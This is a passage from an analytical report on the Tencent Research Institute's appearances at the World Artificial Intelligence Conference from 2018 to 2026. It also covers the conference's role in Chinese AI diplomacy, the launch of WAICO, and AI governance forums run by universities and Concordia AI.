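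Qian translated Wang's essay, believing it should not "only live within the Chinese internet". Wang wrote the essay alone, and his colleagues may disagree with him, whereas the 2024 report had five institutional authors, three of them at Tencent. The essay is therefore weak evidence that the institute first championed value alignment and then turned against it, though someone who reads it after ChinAI's issues on the report could easily conclude that.

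## The World Artificial Intelligence Conference and other forums

WAIC is a trade fair and political meeting held in Shanghai every year since 2018. In 2021 the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the city government hosted it together, according to CUHK (2021). It is one of the best occasions for a think tank to present its ideas to officials in person. Tencent Research Institute's clearest appearances there were in 2019 and 2020, both at a forum that Tencent ran. By 2026 the conference mattered far more to the government. Universities and Concordia AI ran the best-documented governance forums that year, while Tencent launched products.

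### What WAIC is for

Li Qiang spoke at the conference's opening in 2020 as the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (2020). He returned as premier in 2024 and 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that no official of that rank had attended before 2024. China Daily reported that the organisers also added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the conference's name in 2024.

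The 2025 conference produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation, including shared platforms for safety testing, a global framework for exchanging information about threats, and systems for tracing misuse. Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect, because it came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no public body was responsible for carrying it out. Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, without giving a timetable.

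A year later, in July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech in his first appearance at WAIC, and China launched that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS at Tsinghua University. The CAC published an initiative on governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the state planning agency published a plan for international cooperation on AI.

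The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference saw it mainly as diplomacy. Johanna Costigan thought the intended audience was the many countries without a leading AI laboratory. Kendra Schaefer called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance, but wanted to see more countries join before believing in it. Rebecca Arcesati noted that Xi had spoken of "loss of control", apparently his first known reference to that risk from AI. She was not sure that China's leaders meant the same thing by the term as alignment researchers abroad do.

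Documents like these are finished before the conference opens, so an outside researcher can do little to change them in Shanghai. Researchers have more opportunity to influence policy at the smaller forums. Samm Sacks, another DigiChina contributor, attended several on AI agents, where speakers asked whether an agent should have legal status, whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers, and how agents from different countries should work together. Regulators have not settled most of these questions, so a researcher can still raise them before drafting begins.

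WAIC had more than 100 smaller forums in 2025. Concordia AI counted 16 on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. Companies have been able to run such forums since the first WAIC, in September 2018. At that conference, Google held a half-day event for more than 1,000 people, and one of its vice presidents explained the company's AI principles, according to Google's China blog (2018).

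Chinese companies often share credit for a forum with an official or semi-official body. *Forum Introduction*, by the AI company SenseTime, describes a forum hosted by the AI committee of the national federation of industry and commerce, organised by SenseTime, and guided by the WAIC organising committee. A deputy mayor of Shanghai was scheduled to speak first. Such a speech is part of the format and shows that the city approved of the event, but not that the speaker accepted the company's views on regulation.

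### Tencent's forum and the institute's part in it

Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, gave a keynote on the first day of the 2018 conference. He warned that criminals were using AI to target fraud more precisely and called for global cooperation, according to Xu (2018), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*. Ma also said that Tencent, which had just opened a regional headquarters in Shanghai, wanted to work with local AI companies.

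*Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) reports that on the same occasion, possibly in the same speech, Ma asked the industry whether AI would be known, controlled, available and reliable. These questions closely match Tencent's four AI ethics principles, which hold that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The World Economic Forum (2019) gives only "late 2018" as the date when Ma proposed the principles. He therefore probably raised the ideas at WAIC, though there is no sign that he presented them there as a finished framework.

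The institute did much of the later work on the principles. According to its own page on them, Ma proposed the principles and Si translated and elaborated them, choosing the English acronym ARCC because it sounds like "ark". "Available" included fairness and wide access, "reliable" covered testing, security and privacy, and "controllable" meant that people should keep effective control, including over any future system more capable than they are. On "comprehensible", the institute favoured explaining a system's decisions over disclosing its technology, partly to protect intellectual property. That position is defensible, but it also suits Tencent, which has algorithms to protect. The institute called ethics "just the beginning" and listed standards, regulation, criminal law and international law after it.

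Tencent Research Institute also shared the principles abroad. The slides for its *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), posted on the site of the LF AI Foundation, an open-source software body, largely repeat the web page, but they replace "political security" with "social" security in the list of things a reliable system must protect. The slides also recommend building ethics into the design of "value-aligned" AI, almost four years before the institute's long report on alignment.

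In 2019 Tencent held a WAIC forum on "AI for Good", with five keynote speeches and a roundtable. Tencent Cloud Developer's *2019 World AI Conference* (2019), a preview of the event, listed nine speakers. Seven worked for Tencent, including Cheng Mingxia, a director at the institute, whom the preview described as promoting links between technology and social science. The other six ran laboratories, cloud businesses and regional operations. The two speakers from outside Tencent were an Intel executive and a business commentator. The preview mentioned no government official or research report, so the forum is evidence of little more than the institute's place in Tencent's public presentation of its AI.

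The institute was more prominent in 2020, when Si launched Tencent's AI white paper at the company's forum. He said AI should be "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable", the four words Ma had used in 2018. Si also mentioned that Li Keqiang, then the premier, had visited a Tencent data centre in Guizhou days earlier and encouraged the company to make better use of its data. Tencent's access to senior officials did not seem to depend on the institute's speeches. Tencent described the conference as a chance for companies to discuss trends and form partnerships.

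It is unclear what the institute did at the next three conferences. Its absence from general accounts would be weak evidence that it was inactive, because WAIC hosts so many events. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021) reported 108 forums, 1,261 speakers and 383 million online views for 2021, but ranked only the ten events with the largest audiences. A general forum on AI governance made that list, though the opening ceremony drew by far the largest audience.

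Tencent may have launched its 2024 report on ten trends in large models at WAIC. The report came out in July, the month of the conference. Zhang Lijun, who sat on its editorial board with Si, ran Tencent's East China headquarters and had been listed on the program for the 2019 forum. Neither the date nor the board's membership establishes that the launch took place there.

Tencent's presence in 2025 and 2026 is much better documented and was commercial. In 2025 the company promoted AI agents, released a model that generates three-dimensional scenes, and introduced a software platform for robots, according to KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases* (2025). In 2026 it held an "AI Applications Forum". The announcement from Tencent (2026) covered robotics models, a platform on which businesses build agents, and an app for WorkBuddy, its AI work assistant, but did not mention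 governance or the institute. There is no record of the institute running a governance forum at either conference, though it could have held or joined one of the more than 100 small events on the programme without attracting much notice.

### Who ran the governance forums in 2026

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) ran a WAIC forum for the fourth year in a row. More than 300 people attended, and the forum had over 150,000 online views, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The speakers included the head of the United Nations Development Programme and a former president of Mongolia. Tsinghua researchers presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

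*2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026) formally lists Huawei as the forum's co-organiser. Huawei's vice president for standardisation joined a panel on what China could contribute to global governance. Alibaba Cloud co-organised a forum that Fudan University and its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance held on 17 July. According to the centre's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026), an Alibaba executive explained there how the company's Qoder business builds security into its agents. The guests included the UN's envoy for digital technology, a Cameroonian minister and a deputy director of Shanghai's economy and information technology commission. The centre released an index of AI governance in 40 economies and a new version of its software for ethics reviews.

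Huawei and Alibaba thus got their executives into governance discussions held under a university's name. Tencent used a similar approach when it wrote the 2024 alignment report with university partners, but it has no documented equivalent at WAIC in 2026. Tsinghua and Fudan's published guest lists do not name anyone from the CAC, so even these well-connected forums are not evidence of direct contact with the regulator that matters most to Tencent.

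Concordia AI held a forum on the safety of advanced AI and agents. Its speakers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG. Concordia AI also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models. It had published its annual report on AI safety in China a few days before the conference opened.

One former member of the institute did have a part in the Fudan forum. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a report for it on the ethics of superintelligence (超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对) and listed Cao Jianfeng of Shenzhen University among eleven advisers. Cao was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*. The biography in the Fudan report leaves out his years at Tencent, but it matches the Berggruen biography on his law doctorate, his university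 post and his positions on two AI ethics committees.

Cao speaks regularly at WAIC, according to the Berggruen Institute. He spent eleven years at Tencent, so he probably gave some of those talks as a Tencent Research Institute researcher. In July 2026 Fudan listed him as an academic. His fellow advisers included a vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that works on AI standards. People in such positions can bring ideas from a company's think tank into universities and standards work, but appearing on the same list doesn't show that Cao and the vice president discussed anything.

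The Fudan report also contains the clearest trace of the institute's ideas at the 2026 conference. In a footnote, Yang and colleagues praised the institute's new slogan, 让人放心，把人放大 (roughly, "put people at ease and extend what they can do"). They thought it dealt well with the relation between products and values, and saw it as a continuation of the older "tech for good". Elsewhere they sorted ethical issues by their effect on innovation. They placed fairness and digital divides among the issues that hold innovation back, treated value alignment as largely an engineering problem, and cited "tech for good" as an idea that encourages innovation and deserves legal backing. This classification is very favorable to Tencent, but one of the report's advisers had just left the institute, so the praise may not reflect independent interest.

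Foreign coverage of WAIC included little about the institute. DigiChina's contributors wrote about Xi, WAICO and the release of a new model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not mention the institute. Concordia AI's recap of 2025 covered mainly officials, scientists and safety commitments. It did not have space for all 16 governance forums, and an event on AI and employment, for example, would have been outside its subject.

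That recap does describe one forum that led to published texts outsiders can compare with later rules. At a session on development and safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association presented revised safety commitments for AI companies. CAICT and the AIIA, which also advise regulators, then published the names of 22 signatories and summaries of how companies were putting the commitments into practice. The institute's known appearances at WAIC have left speeches and a white paper, which show what Tencent wanted officials to hear but contain no reply from an official and no commitment to act.

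### Hong Kong

In Hong Kong the institute has organised events itself, such as a May 2026 forum with the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong (HKU). Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania and Si gave the two keynote speeches, with Si speaking on how AI changes organisations and individuals' experience. Si is also a senior research fellow at HKU, according to his CUHK Law profile. These ties give the institute's work an academic setting outside mainland China and bring it into contact with foreign scholars such as Yoo.

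The programme was mostly about work, with a closing session on medicine. It is hard to tell how much the forum dealt with regulation, because HKU Faculty of Law described Yoo's speech as being about employment in an English caption and about international perspectives on AI governance in the Chinese one. The faculty described the guests as coming from academia, industry and the public, and named no officials.

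Hong Kong also has its own legal system, so a forum there is not closely tied to the consultations in which the CAC drafts mainland rules. Nothing published about the forum indicates that a professor who attended has gone on to advise a ministry, though one might. The commercial connection is clearer, since the forum featured WorkBuddy two months before Tencent launched the standalone app at WAIC.
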